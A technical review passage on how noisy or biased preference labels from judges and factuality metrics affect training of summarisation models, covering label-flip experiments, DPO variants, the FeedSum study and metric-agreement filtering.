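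*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) reports a similar result in simulated robots, where a reward model learns from comparisons between short stretches of movement. The study used RIME, a training method that filters out labels that clash with the reward model's predictions. With 30% wrong labels, a simulated cheetah's average return was 473 when the errors were uniform, but 182 when they fell on pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards. In a walking task, however, the return was higher when errors fell on such pairs (498) than when they were uniform (363). Each result is an average of only five runs, which varied widely.

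At least one of three methods without a filter beat RIME in 94% of the cheetah tests, 63% of the walking tests and 56% of the four-legged robot tests. If all four methods were equally good, at least one of the other three would beat RIME 75% of the time, so only the cheetah results count against it.

Errors that depend on the pair can also be less harmful than random ones. Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images, judge pictures from a task of balancing a pole on a cart. It was wrong on 45.8% of pairs, mostly when the pictures were nearly identical, but the controller trained on its labels got a return of −201, against −2,237 for uniform errors at the same rate. A 32-billion-parameter version was wrong on only 7.0% of pairs, but its labels led to a worse return than uniform errors did, −158 against −22. This reversal rests on a single run.

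These results are compatible with Wu's. A label changes a reward model roughly in proportion to the difference between the two items it compares. If two pictures are almost the same, a wrong label changes little. But two replies can have equal rewards because one is more polite and the other more accurate. A wrong label then teaches the model something false about both qualities.

The finding about near-identical pictures offers little reassurance about factuality. Two pictures of almost the same scene should get almost the same reward, but two summaries that differ only in whether they give a figure as £340,000 or £430,000 should not. A wrong label on that pair teaches the reward model only to prefer the wrong figure.

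### Correcting for errors in training

The only experiment on summaries compares methods for training on labels that contain errors. Qu and colleagues randomly flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the human labels on Reddit summaries, then trained Llama-2-7B with standard DPO and five modified versions of it. GPT-5.1 compared each modified version's summaries of 800 posts with those from standard DPO trained at the same flip rate. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each modified version won; the rest were losses or ties.

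| Method | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 14.1 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| IPO | 10.0 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| rDPO | 45.4 | 53.6 | 52.4 |
| Dr.DPO | 55.4 | 60.9 | 49.6 |
| PACMR-DPO | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

The first method, cDPO, softens each label to $1-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, as described earlier. At a flip rate of 20%, it lost to standard DPO on 36% of posts and won on 14%. The flip formula suggests that cDPO did worse because softening labels that already contain flips shrinks the gap a second time. The flips reduce a true preference of 0.9 to 0.74, and softening lowers the learned preference further, to $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.74$, or 0.64.

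rDPO works in the opposite direction. If $\ell(\Delta)$ is the usual loss when the label is right and $\ell(-\Delta)$ the loss when it is reversed, it uses

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) - \epsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

This formula equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over random flips. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, each label counts 1.33 times for the summary it names and −0.33 times for the other, which makes training more erratic. The developer also has to know $\epsilon$, and the errors cancel only if the flip rate is the same for every pair. If the formula were applied to the judge that accepts any day, with $\epsilon$ set to its average flip rate of 0.1, it would strengthen the false preference for wrong days.

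Qu and colleagues' own method, PACMR-DPO, learns a weight for each training pair, favouring weights that keep the model's preferences the same when the post is translated into Chinese and back. On the summaries, the average weight was 0.72 for intact labels and 0.33 for flipped ones when 20% of labels were flipped, and 0.56 and 0.41 when 40% were, so the method picked out many of the flips. A much simpler rule, which weights each pair by the model's own probability for the labelled winner, won 55.0%, 61.5% and 49.4% of comparisons. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving more weight to labels that match the model's existing preferences.

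PACMR-DPO's benefit may not come from handling errors. It won about 61% of the time at every flip rate tested, but the comparison has no run at 0%, where a method that only corrects errors should have no advantage. The comparison also lacks a summariser trained on clean labels, so it can't show how much the flips reduced summary quality. The win rates measure overall preference, not factuality.

Pan and colleagues designed their method, SelectiveRM, for errors that depend on the text. It compares each label with the reward model's predictions for texts of similar meaning and leaves out a set fraction of the labels, those that fit worst. They tested it on three general and safety datasets in which each answer has its own score, after flipping labels in the training data. Reward models trained the ordinary way explained 9%, 40% and 64% of the variation in the clean test labels, and those trained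 with SelectiveRM explained 31%, 46% and 77%. The best of 15 rival correction methods explained nearly as much, at 28%, 46% and 75%.

Training language models with these reward models gave smaller gains. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.953 to 0.965 for LLaMA2-7B, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. SelectiveRM also had some help in the main tests, because its inputs were representations of the texts from an existing reward model that had already learned to tell good answers from bad ones.

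Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail if errors look like a genuine pattern. A judge that accepts any day a summary gives makes errors of this kind. Its wrong labels agree with those on similar summaries, so SelectiveRM is unlikely to drop them. If the judge did occasionally catch a wrong day, the correct label would disagree with the others, and SelectiveRM might remove it.

Clean labels from outside the judge can help. Qu and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a developer can use them to choose weights that recover the right preferences. But the proof requires that, for every pair, the judge has some chance of giving either label. If the judge always prefers the summary with the wrong day, there are no correct labels to weight more heavily. Weighting can at most make the wrong labels count for very little, and the developer then needs new labels on that kind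 of pair.

To find out which kind that is, people have to check some of the judge's labels and sort the results by type of error. In the invented example, a random check of 100 labels would include roughly ten pairs about days, and the judge would have mislabelled all of them.

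## FeedSum: one summariser trained on the verdicts of four judges

Experiments with flipped labels control the error rate but don't reproduce a real judge's mistakes. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) had language models judge the same summaries in four ways, then trained a separate copy of the summariser Llama 3 8B on each set of labels. Unlike Google's main comparisons, theirs measured factuality separately from overall quality. They trained with DPO, so the results are for the summariser itself, not a reward model.

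### From 14,000 documents to 92,000 pairs

The documents came from seven existing datasets, 2,000 from each, covering news articles, how-to guides, government reports, medical papers, everyday conversations, interviews and meetings. Thirteen models summarised them. Three were older, specialised summarisers (BART, Pegasus and a version of Flan-T5), seven were open language models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, and three were commercial models (Claude Instant, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo). Llama 3 8B was not among them, so it was trained only on other models' summaries.

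This produced 182,000 summaries. Song and colleagues dropped those whose documents were too long for the judge and those for which the judge's output was unusable. The remaining 125,000 make up the FeedSum dataset. Government reports lost the most, with only 31% of their summaries remaining, compared with 85% for how-to guides.

These are the four ways of judging it:

| Set-up | Judge | Output for each summary |
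|---|---|---|
| Small judge | Llama 3 8B | One rating of overall quality, from 1 to 5 |
| Large judge | Llama 3 70B | One rating of overall quality, from 1 to 5 |
| Three ratings | Llama 3 70B | Ratings from 1 to 5 for factuality, completeness and conciseness, then averaged |
| Sentence checks | Llama 3 70B | Percentages for the same three qualities, then averaged |

Song and colleagues used one rule to turn scores into pairs. The winner had to score at least 4 (or 80%), and the loser at least one point (or 20 percentage points) less. Sentence checks yielded 92,000 pairs, so they used that number for every set-up.

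### Checking one sentence at a time

The sentence checks follow a method that Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, developed for evaluating summaries. The judge reads the article and the summary, writes a short reason for each summary sentence and puts the sentence in one of nine categories: no error, seven types of factual error, or some other error. In a separate call, the judge reads the summary with a list of key facts, which are short statements of one point each. It decides which key facts follow from the summary and which sentences convey them. This gives three scores:

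- Factuality is the share of sentences with no error.
- Completeness is the share of key facts that the summary covers.
- Conciseness is the share of sentences that convey a key fact.

Suppose the key facts of the Harwick article are that the library will close, that repairs will cost £340,000, that they will take six months and that readers can use the Mill Road branch. A correct summary with one sentence for each fact scores 100% on all three measures. If a second summary is identical except that it gives the cost as £430,000, one of its four sentences is wrong, one of the four key facts is missing and one of the four sentences conveys no key fact. All three scores fall to 75%, so its average is 25 points lower than the correct summary's, which is enough for the two to make a training pair.

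If the cost is right but the first sentence says that the council voted on Wednesday instead of Tuesday, factuality still falls to 75%. However, the summary covers every key fact, so its average is 92%. The gap is only 8 points, and the rule discards the pair. For two summaries that are equally complete and concise, factuality would have to differ by 60 points to produce a label. A summary with errors in 60% of its sentences could be a winner if its other two scores were perfect.

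A different problem with ratings from 1 to 5 is that they cluster. The small judge gave most summaries a 3 or a 4, whichever model had written them. The large judge rarely gave a language model's summary less than a 4, whether it rated overall quality or the three qualities separately. Counting errors spreads the scores out, because a summary with one bad sentence in four can't get the same factuality score as one with none.

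The counts are also more repeatable, though only slightly for factuality. Song, Su and colleagues ran GPT-4 three times on the same summaries. For conciseness, agreement between the runs was 0.91 with sentence checks and 0.76 with G-Eval, which uses 1-to-5 ratings. For factuality, it was 0.92 with sentence checks and 0.91 with G-Eval.

Sentence checks were also no more accurate than G-Eval on factuality. With GPT-4 as the judge, their correlation with human factuality scores was 0.83, while G-Eval's was 0.84. Sentence checks did correlate better with human scores for completeness (0.69 against 0.31) and conciseness (0.51 against 0.31). Part of that gap arose because G-Eval rated relevance and coherence instead, but versions adapted to rate completeness and conciseness still did worse than sentence checks.

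### Judge quality and the trained summariser

Song and colleagues measured the quality of the labels by comparing each set-up's scores with human scores from UniSumEval, a dataset whose detailed annotations cost more than $30,000. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rank the summaries identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They then tested the trained summarisers on 1,400 new documents, using an automatic evaluator that also relies on sentence checks.

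| Source of the labels | Correlation with people | Factuality | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.632 |
| Small judge | 0.358 | 0.836 | 0.594 | 0.453 | 0.628 |
| Large judge | 0.470 | 0.878 | 0.595 | 0.514 | 0.662 |
| Three ratings | 0.589 | 0.889 | 0.581 | 0.516 | 0.662 |
| Sentence checks | 0.649 | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.735 |

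Training on the small judge's labels made the summariser less factual. A different summariser, Gemma 2B, also got worse, with factuality falling from 0.558 to 0.507. Random errors would mainly weaken the training signal, so a fall suggests that the labels were biased towards summaries with factual errors, perhaps because those summaries covered more or read better. This is a guess, because Song and colleagues don't analyse the judge's mistakes. The small judge was also the same model as the first summariser, and had no obvious advantage in spotting the errors that summariser would make.

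Factuality rose with correlation in all four cases, but not in proportion. Moving from one rating to three raised the correlation by 0.119 but factuality by only 0.011, and the average score didn't change. Moving from three ratings to sentence checks raised the correlation by only 0.060 but factuality by 0.042.

The correlations also favour sentence checks somewhat, because the human scores in UniSumEval are themselves shares of sentences and key facts. The correlations are for the average of the three qualities, so they don't show how well each judge detected factual errors.

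### What changed besides the judge

The small and large judges used the same prompt and the same scale, so comparing them isolates the choice of model. The other comparisons change several things at once, including which models' summaries win and lose. This table gives the percentage of winners and losers that came from each group:

| Set-up | Older summarisers: winners, losers | Open language models: winners, losers | Commercial models: winners, losers |
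|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge | 10.7, 60.7 | 56.3, 29.6 | 33.0, 9.7 |
| Large judge | 6.2, 74.4 | 59.4, 23.3 | 34.4, 2.3 |
| Three ratings | 5.1, 81.2 | 60.9, 18.5 | 34.0, 0.3 |
| Sentence checks | 19.3, 30.9 | 55.1, 50.2 | 25.6, 18.9 |

With three ratings, four in five losing summaries came from an older summariser. Such pairs mostly teach a model to write like a modern language model, which Llama 3 8B already did. With sentence checks, 69% of losing summaries came from language models, so many more pairs showed the summariser the kinds of mistakes it might make itself. This could explain much of the improvement even if the verdicts were hardly more accurate. One could test this by selecting pairs from the sentence-check labels with the same mix of winners and losers as under three ratings, but the paper includes no such run.

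Winners under sentence checks also had to meet a stricter standard. Song and colleagues convert percentages to ratings by dividing the scale into five equal bands, so 80% is the bottom of the top band. These winners therefore had to score the equivalent of a 5, whereas a 4 was enough elsewhere.

The sentence checks also used key facts, which a language model extracted from the human-written summary that came with each document. The judge didn't have these facts in the other set-ups. A developer whose documents have no human summaries would need another source of key facts and would probably get less accurate scores for completeness and conciseness.

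Human summaries can include details that aren't in the article. In one training example, a radio report covers a visit to Washington by Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. One of its five key facts is that officials described the visit as private, but that isn't in the transcript, so no factual summary could include it. When Song and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the human summaries directly, its factuality fell to 0.774, perhaps because of such unsupported details.

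The judge also made a mistake in this example. It credited the winning summary with the key fact that Zardari was visiting Washington, but the sentence it cited doesn't include that fact. The winner would have won without this credit, since it averaged 87% and the loser 45%. The losing summary included a made-up attack on the US embassy in Islamabad.

With sentence checks, factuality rose from 0.914 with 13,000 training pairs to 0.937 with 23,000, then levelled off, at 0.931 with 92,000. Conciseness kept rising, from 0.594 to 0.659.

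### The evaluator and the fourth judge are the same

The automatic evaluator was Llama 3 70B with the sentence-check prompts and key facts from human summaries, as in the fourth set-up. It therefore tends to miss the same kinds of error that it missed when it labelled the training data.

Song and colleagues repeated the evaluation with GPT-4o in place of Llama 3 70B. They also had crowd workers check 70 summaries from each summariser, with three people on each task. The table shows how much factuality changed from the untrained model under each evaluation:

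| Source of the labels | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.034 |
| Large judge | +0.014 | +0.016 | +0.045 |
| Three ratings | +0.025 | +0.017 | +0.023 |
| Sentence checks | +0.067 | +0.037 | +0.078 |

Sentence checks have the best result in every column, so their lead isn't due only to the choice of evaluator. But with GPT-4o as the evaluator instead of Llama 3 70B, their gain was only a little over half as large, and their lead over three ratings fell from 0.042 to 0.020. The gains from the large judge's overall rating and from three ratings changed much less. This is what one would expect if the summariser had partly learned to score well with Llama 3 70B in particular.

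The gain in the human results is no smaller, but 70 summaries allow only a rough estimate of it. If every summary were either entirely right or entirely wrong, which makes the uncertainty as large as possible, the gain of 0.078 would be about two standard errors. The other changes in the last column could easily be due to chance, as could the lead of sentence checks over the large judge's overall rating (0.980 against 0.947).

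Human raters also found the summariser trained on the small judge's labels more complete (up from 0.636 to 0.669) and more concise (up from 0.784 to 0.826). Its average score rose from 0.774 to 0.787, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop in factuality.

Changing the evaluator also has risks. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested judges on short highlights from hotel descriptions and reviews, and found that some models mark too many errors and others too few. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2024) found that expert readers noticed differences between language models and smaller trained summarisers that language-model judges missed. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B may therefore miss some of the same problems.

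Oh and colleagues had Llama 3 70B check more than 100,000 summaries from the same seven sources, sentence by sentence. It flagged 33% of sentences in summaries of everyday conversations, 11% in summaries of news and 5% in summaries of government reports. Summaries of reports may contain fewer errors, or the judge may miss more of them when it has thousands of words to search. Its verdicts alone are not enough to tell which.

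### Training on one quality at a time

Song and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on sentence-check labels that used only one of the three scores. The last column averages the results.

| Score used for the labels | Factuality | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.632 |
| Factuality | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 | 0.735 |
| Completeness | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 | 0.641 |
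| Conciseness | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 | 0.754 |
| Average of all three | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.735 |

Each score improved most when the labels used that score alone, but another score usually fell. Training for completeness lowered factuality by 0.018, plausibly because a summary with more information has more room for errors. Training for conciseness lowered completeness by 0.090.

Training for factuality alone barely reduced completeness, but it raised conciseness by 0.236. This may be because a summariser can avoid errors by leaving out doubtful details. A sentence that omits details or uses broader terms is still factual under the rating guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*.

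The summariser trained on labels based on all three scores was 0.011 lower in factuality, 0.027 lower in conciseness and 0.037 higher in completeness than the one trained for factuality alone. Song and colleagues also averaged the parameters of the three single-score summarisers, but the resulting model did worse on all three qualities than the one trained on the combined score.

The average is a questionable target, though. The summariser trained only for conciseness has the highest average in the table, 0.754, despite covering fewer than half the key facts. Conciseness had the most room to improve, so it can have the largest effect on the average. Automatic conciseness scores also start low because many of the human summaries are very short. The human summaries of how-to guides average about seven words and 1.4 key facts, so a summary that correctly adds a second or third point often loses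 marks.

### The same labels with other training methods

Good labels didn't guarantee a more factual summariser. Song and colleagues trained a reward model on the 92,000 sentence-check pairs, then used it to train the summariser by reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation. The summariser scored 0.842 for factuality, below both the untrained model's 0.864 and the 0.931 that DPO reached with the same labels.

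Song and colleagues blame the reward model, which they had also built from Llama 3 8B. Its scores correlated at 0.781 with Llama 3 70B's evaluations on the test documents, and they consider it too small to learn the scoring well. Too much optimisation could also have contributed, as in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment with weak penalties. The reinforcement learning ran for 30,000 steps, five times as many as DPO.

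KTO, a method that learns from summaries marked individually as good or bad, lowered factuality further, to 0.809, but raised conciseness to 0.788. Training the summariser to imitate the highest-scoring summary of each document gave a factuality of 0.894. With the same judge, factuality ranged from 0.809 to 0.931 depending on the training method. That range is wider than the range across judges under DPO, 0.836 to 0.931, although Song and colleagues didn't tune every method equally.

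### What later studies found

Researchers have since used the same three qualities in other ways. *ReFeed* (2025) uses feedback on all three to revise finished summaries. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (Liu, Ding and Henao, 2026) tested whether a user can choose between completeness and conciseness with a prompt. The tests included SummLlama, the public name of the Llama 3 8B summariser trained on sentence checks.

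SummLlama stayed too concise even when prompted for a more complete summary. This also happened on product reviews and medical questions, which were not in its training data. The preference for brevity it learned from the labels evidently outweighed the instruction.

Liu, Ding and Henao trained their own version of Llama 3.1 8B on FeedSum, using a loss that depends on the prompt. If the prompt calls for completeness, training favours summaries whose completeness is high relative to their conciseness, and it does the reverse if the prompt calls for conciseness. They then gave five people pairs of the model's summaries with equal numbers of sentences. The raters judged the summary written under the more completeness-oriented prompt to be more complete 85% of the time on average, with individual rates from 65% to 95%.

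Their main evaluation used sentence checks with GPT-4o as the judge, and their training scores came from the same method. They call it an "imperfect proxy" for human judgement and added a second evaluator, G-Eval+, in case the summariser had only learned to score well by that method. Their model still beat SummLlama under G-Eval+, but nearly every model, including theirs in some settings, now leaned towards conciseness when prompted for a complete or balanced summary. How much the prompt appears to control the summary therefore depends partly on the evaluator.

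## Labels from factuality metrics that must agree

FeedSum's best labels required a large judge and a human-written summary of every document, but two other studies used much cheaper labels. Choi and colleagues needed no judge, because each label depended only on how the summariser had produced the two texts. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (May 2026), three researchers at the University of Bristol scored both summaries in each pair with two small factuality metrics and kept the pair only if the metrics agreed on the winner.

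### Always preferring the beam-search summary

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and there are several ways to turn those probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each with every possible token, and keeps only the most probable results. The number it keeps is the beam size. Choi and colleagues used a beam size of six.

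Suppose a summary of the Harwick article has reached "The repairs will". The model gives "cost" a probability of 0.5 and "take" 0.4. After "cost", its probability is spread over several figures, so the most likely token has only 0.3, while "six" has 0.9 after "take". Greedy decoding picks "cost" and produces a continuation with a probability of 0.15. Beam search with a beam size of two keeps both options and finds "take six", with a probability of 0.36. Beam search tends to give more factual summaries, perhaps partly because it can avoid continuations where the model has no strongly preferred token.

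Choi and colleagues used that tendency as a rule, always labelling the beam-search summary the winner and a randomly sampled one the loser. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they sampled at a temperature of 5, at which a token 1,000 times as probable as another is drawn only about four times as often. On Reddit posts, the winners averaged 89.2 on AlignScore, which runs from 0 to 100, and the losers averaged 24.7.

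Few of those labels can have been wrong, but the losing texts were close to gibberish, so the summariser could learn little from them. Training raised its AlignScore from 89.2 to 91.6. When Choi and colleagues reversed the rule, making the sampled text the winner, the score fell only to 87.6. Text that improbable can become many times more probable and still never appear in the output.

### Why the rule fails on similar pairs

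A more useful pair would contain two plausible summaries that differ in a detail, but the rule that metrics must agree fails on such pairs. *Optimising Factual Consistency* reports average AlignScores for BART, a 2019 summariser with 406 million parameters, on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The best beam-search summary averaged 61.9, the second-best 61.5, the greedy one 58.9 and a random sample 19.2.

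An average lead of three points over greedy decoding is weak evidence about which summary is better in any single pair. If the two scores always differed by 30 points, for example, beam search would win 55% of pairs and lose 45%. The top beam-search summary would win barely more than half of its pairs against the second-best one. The rule labels the top summary as the winner in every pair, so nearly half of its labels could be wrong.

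BART's AlignScore fell from 61.9 to 36.3 after training with the rule on pairs of beam-search and greedy summaries. Choi and colleagues had seen a similar drop with GPT-J, from 89.2 to 52.0. GPT-J's ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, fell from 26.7 to 0.9, so the model had nearly stopped writing summaries.

The two studies explain the collapse differently. Choi and colleagues think the model was confused because the summaries in each pair were too similar. The Bristol researchers blame wrong labels, and they have the better evidence. BART's score rose to 86.1 when metrics labelled the same kind of pair, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

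But wrong labels can't be the whole explanation either. Labels that are right about half the time should leave a summariser's score roughly unchanged, as happened when the rule labelled pairs of best and second-best beam-search summaries (62.0). The DPO loss may be part of the problem, because it depends only on how much the winner's probability has grown relative to the loser's. Doubling the winner's probability and leaving the loser's alone gives the same loss as halving the winner's and quartering the loser's. Training can therefore make both summaries less probable, along with everything they have in common. Neither study tests whether this happened.

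### SBERTScore and SummaC

The first of the two metrics, SBERTScore, measures similarity of meaning. Ye, Simpson and Santos Rodriguez (2024), in *Using Similarity to Evaluate Factual Consistency in Summaries*, built it from an existing model that turns a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way. SBERTScore finds the article sentence closest to each summary sentence and averages the results:

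$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i\,\cos\big(e(d_i), e(s_j)\big)$$

Here $e$ maps a sentence to its vector, the $d_i$ are the article's sentences, and the $s_j$ are the summary's $n$ sentences. AlignScore has the same form but replaces the cosine with a probability of support.

But two sentences can be similar without one supporting the other. Ye and colleagues measured the similarity of "I like rainy days because they make me feel relaxed" to three other sentences. A paraphrase scored 0.975. A version that negated both halves scored slightly higher (0.720) than a sentence about enjoying music on rainy days (0.701), which doesn't contradict the original.

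SummaC (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that each article sentence, taken alone, supports each summary sentence. In one of the paper's examples, the four article sentences have probabilities of 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00 of supporting the first summary sentence. A simple version of SummaC keeps the highest probability for each summary sentence, here 0.98, and averages these over the summary.

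The version used for labelling, SummaC-Conv, relies less on a single high value. It sorts the four probabilities into bands of equal width. With five bands, two probabilities fall in the lowest, one in the middle and one in the highest, so the counts are 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. A small trained layer turns these counts into a score for the sentence. The real metric uses 50 bands. Laban and colleagues trained the layer on 10,000 examples from FactCC, an older project that made unfactual summaries by altering correct ones with rules.

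Both metrics are weak on the kind of summary they had to label. On XSum, Ye and colleagues measured an AUC (the chance that a factual summary scores higher than an unfactual one) of 65.3% for SBERTScore and 65.4% for SummaC-Conv. When used to pass or fail these summaries, both metrics missed many wrong noun phrases. SBERTScore flagged 50% of the phrases that misused something in the article and 53% of those that introduced something new, while SummaC-Conv flagged 55% and 64%.

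### Near-identical pairs and the filter

The Bristol researchers paired the best beam-search summary with either the second-best or the greedy one. For BART on XSum, these pairs had similarities of 0.94 and 0.83, compared with 0.35 when a beam-search summary was paired with a randomly sampled one. The researchers wanted the summaries in a pair to differ little in style, so that a label would mostly reflect a difference in facts. Two summaries of the library article that differ only in the cost of repairs would be an ideal pair.

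Each metric labels the summary it scores higher as more factual, however small the gap, and the filter drops the pair if the labels differ. In samples of 1,000 pairs, it dropped between 27% and 37%, depending on the model and dataset.

The drop rate can be used to estimate how accurate the remaining labels are. Suppose each metric picks the right winner 65% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 45.5% of pairs, and 78% of the remaining labels would be right. For BART on XSum, they disagreed on only 28.6% of pairs. At that rate, both are right on 50.7% of pairs and both wrong on 20.7%, so 71% of the remaining labels are right. This estimate is rough, because the AUC comes from summaries of different articles and some pairs contain no factual difference to find. Still, agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the metrics can make the same mistakes.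 Every wrong label that remains is one of these shared mistakes, which are likely to follow a pattern that more data won't remove.

Ye and colleagues had already tried a stricter use of the same two metrics, labelling a summary factual only if it passed both. Balanced accuracy over their whole benchmark was 77.8%, no better than SBERTScore alone (77.9%) or SummaC-Conv alone (78.9%). That test is harder than the filter's task because it requires a label for every summary, while the filter can discard summaries on which the metrics disagree.

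### Results with agreed labels

The Bristol researchers trained four models with DPO. This table gives the models' AlignScores on new articles and posts. For the beam-search rule and the agreed labels, it shows the better result from the two kinds of near-identical pair.

| Dataset and model | Before | Human preferences | Beam-search rule | Agreed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, BART | 61.9 | – | 62.0 | 86.6 |
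| XSum, GPT-J | 59.7 | – | 53.5 | 75.8 |
| XSum, Llama 3.2 3B | 86.1 | – | 79.8 | 88.7 |
| XSum, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 82.5 | – | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| Reddit, BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 94.2 |
| Reddit, GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| Reddit, Llama 3.2 3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 86.4 | 93.5 |
| Reddit, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 89.1 | – | 89.7 | 90.9 |

Agreed labels gave the highest score in every row. The comparison puts the beam-search rule at a disadvantage, because Choi and colleagues designed it for dissimilar pairs. On such pairs, the rule brought BART to 66.4 on XSum, still below the 72.0 reached with agreed labels.

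BART had learned to imitate XSum's human-written summaries, which often contain details that aren't in the article. Llama, which had no such training, started at 86.1. Much of BART's gain of nearly 25 points may therefore come from unlearning a habit that newer models don't have. Llama and DeepSeek (a small distilled version of R1) gained between 0.7 and 2.6 points. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek gained least because the metrics score only the finished summary, not the mistakes in the reasoning before it.

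### Testing the filter

*Optimising Factual Consistency* also reports what happens with one metric alone and with both metrics but no filter. These are the AlignScores for pairs of best and second-best beam-search summaries:

| Dataset and model | Before | SBERTScore | SummaC | Both, no filter | Both, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, BART | 61.9 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| XSum, GPT-J | 59.7 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
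| XSum, Llama | 86.1 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| XSum, DeepSeek | 82.5 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 |
| Reddit, BART | 84.9 | 94.0 | 91.3 | 94.7 | 94.1 |
| Reddit, GPT-J | 89.6 | 92.9 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 93.7 |
| Reddit, Llama | 91.4 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 93.5 |
| Reddit, DeepSeek | 89.1 | 88.7 | 85.6 | 89.2 | 90.9 |

With the beam-and-greedy pairs included, using a single metric left the summariser below its starting score in 13 of 32 cases, nearly all of them with Llama or DeepSeek. Using two metrics never lowered the score, with or without the agreement filter, so adding a second metric seems to matter more than requiring the two to agree.

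The filter raised the score in 11 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in five. Its median effect was a gain of 0.7 points. The three large gains, of 5.8 to 8.1 points, were all for the older models on XSum. For GPT-J on Reddit posts, the filter lowered the score from 95.6 to 93.7, and SummaC alone did better than both metrics with the filter.

Without the filter, a disputed pair apparently enters the training data with both labels. The sum of the two losses is smallest when the summariser has moved towards neither summary, so these pairs keep it near its starting point. Removing them lets the agreed labels move it further, which helps if those labels are good. But each setting has only one score, with no estimate of how much scores vary between training runs, and they could vary a lot. GPT-J trained on SummaC's labels scored 54.1 on XSum with one kind of pair and 73.9 with the other. The filter's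 smaller effects, including most of the drops in score, could be due to chance.

### Human preferences and factual errors

On Reddit posts, training on human preferences lowered AlignScore for all three models tested, most for BART. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, offer a reason. They had one group of crowd workers rate the overall quality of 900 texts, including news summaries, and another group mark ten types of error in the same texts. They then estimated how much each error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most. False statements and misrepresentations of the source also lowered it, but by much less.

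The crowd workers who were looking for errors also missed some. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each error type themselves and found more errors of both these kinds than the workers did. The gap was larger when the model was instructed to sound authoritative and smaller when it was instructed to sound unsure. The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations aren't a neutral standard, but the effect of tone is hard to explain unless confident writing makes errors harder to notice.

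If people merely overlooked errors, a summariser would learn little about factuality from their labels. Its factuality would fall only if people preferred something that tends to come with errors. Assertiveness is one candidate, since its correlation with overall quality ratings was 0.68.

Part of the gap between the columns in the Bristol comparison, which used proximal policy optimisation for human preferences and DPO for its own labels, probably comes from the training method rather than the labels. Choi and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-J, both trained on human preferences for Reddit summaries. AlignScore fell from 89.2 to 83.1 with proximal policy optimisation, but only to 88.1 with DPO.

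### An evaluator related to the labellers

AlignScore and SummaC are both entailment scorers, so a summariser trained on SummaC's verdicts might learn to exploit weaknesses that AlignScore shares. Ramprasad and Wallace found that both metrics are oversensitive to harmless rewording and give unfactual summaries higher scores when an irrelevant sentence from the source is added. Both metrics were also less accurate when word overlap and other surface features pointed to the wrong answer.

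SBERTScore doesn't use entailment, but like SummaC it compares a summary sentence with one article sentence at a time. Both can therefore score a sentence too low when it combines facts from two places in the article, as AlignScore does when the facts fall in different chunks. If both metrics make this mistake on the same pair, the filter keeps the wrong label.

The single-metric results partly test whether AlignScore favours summarisers trained on labels from SummaC, a related metric. If it did, SummaC's labels should have produced higher scores than SBERTScore's. They did so in eight of 16 comparisons, which shows no sign of an advantage for SummaC but can't rule out weaknesses that all three metrics share.

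FactCC, the study's second factuality evaluator, is no more independent, because its classifier and SummaC-Conv's final layer were trained on examples from the same set of altered summaries. Its scores are also unstable. For GPT-J on Reddit posts, Choi and colleagues report that training on human preferences with proximal policy optimisation lowered the FactCC score from 64.2 to 54.4. *Optimising Factual Consistency* reports a rise from 30.9 to 34.1, although the two studies' AlignScores for these models are within two points of each other.

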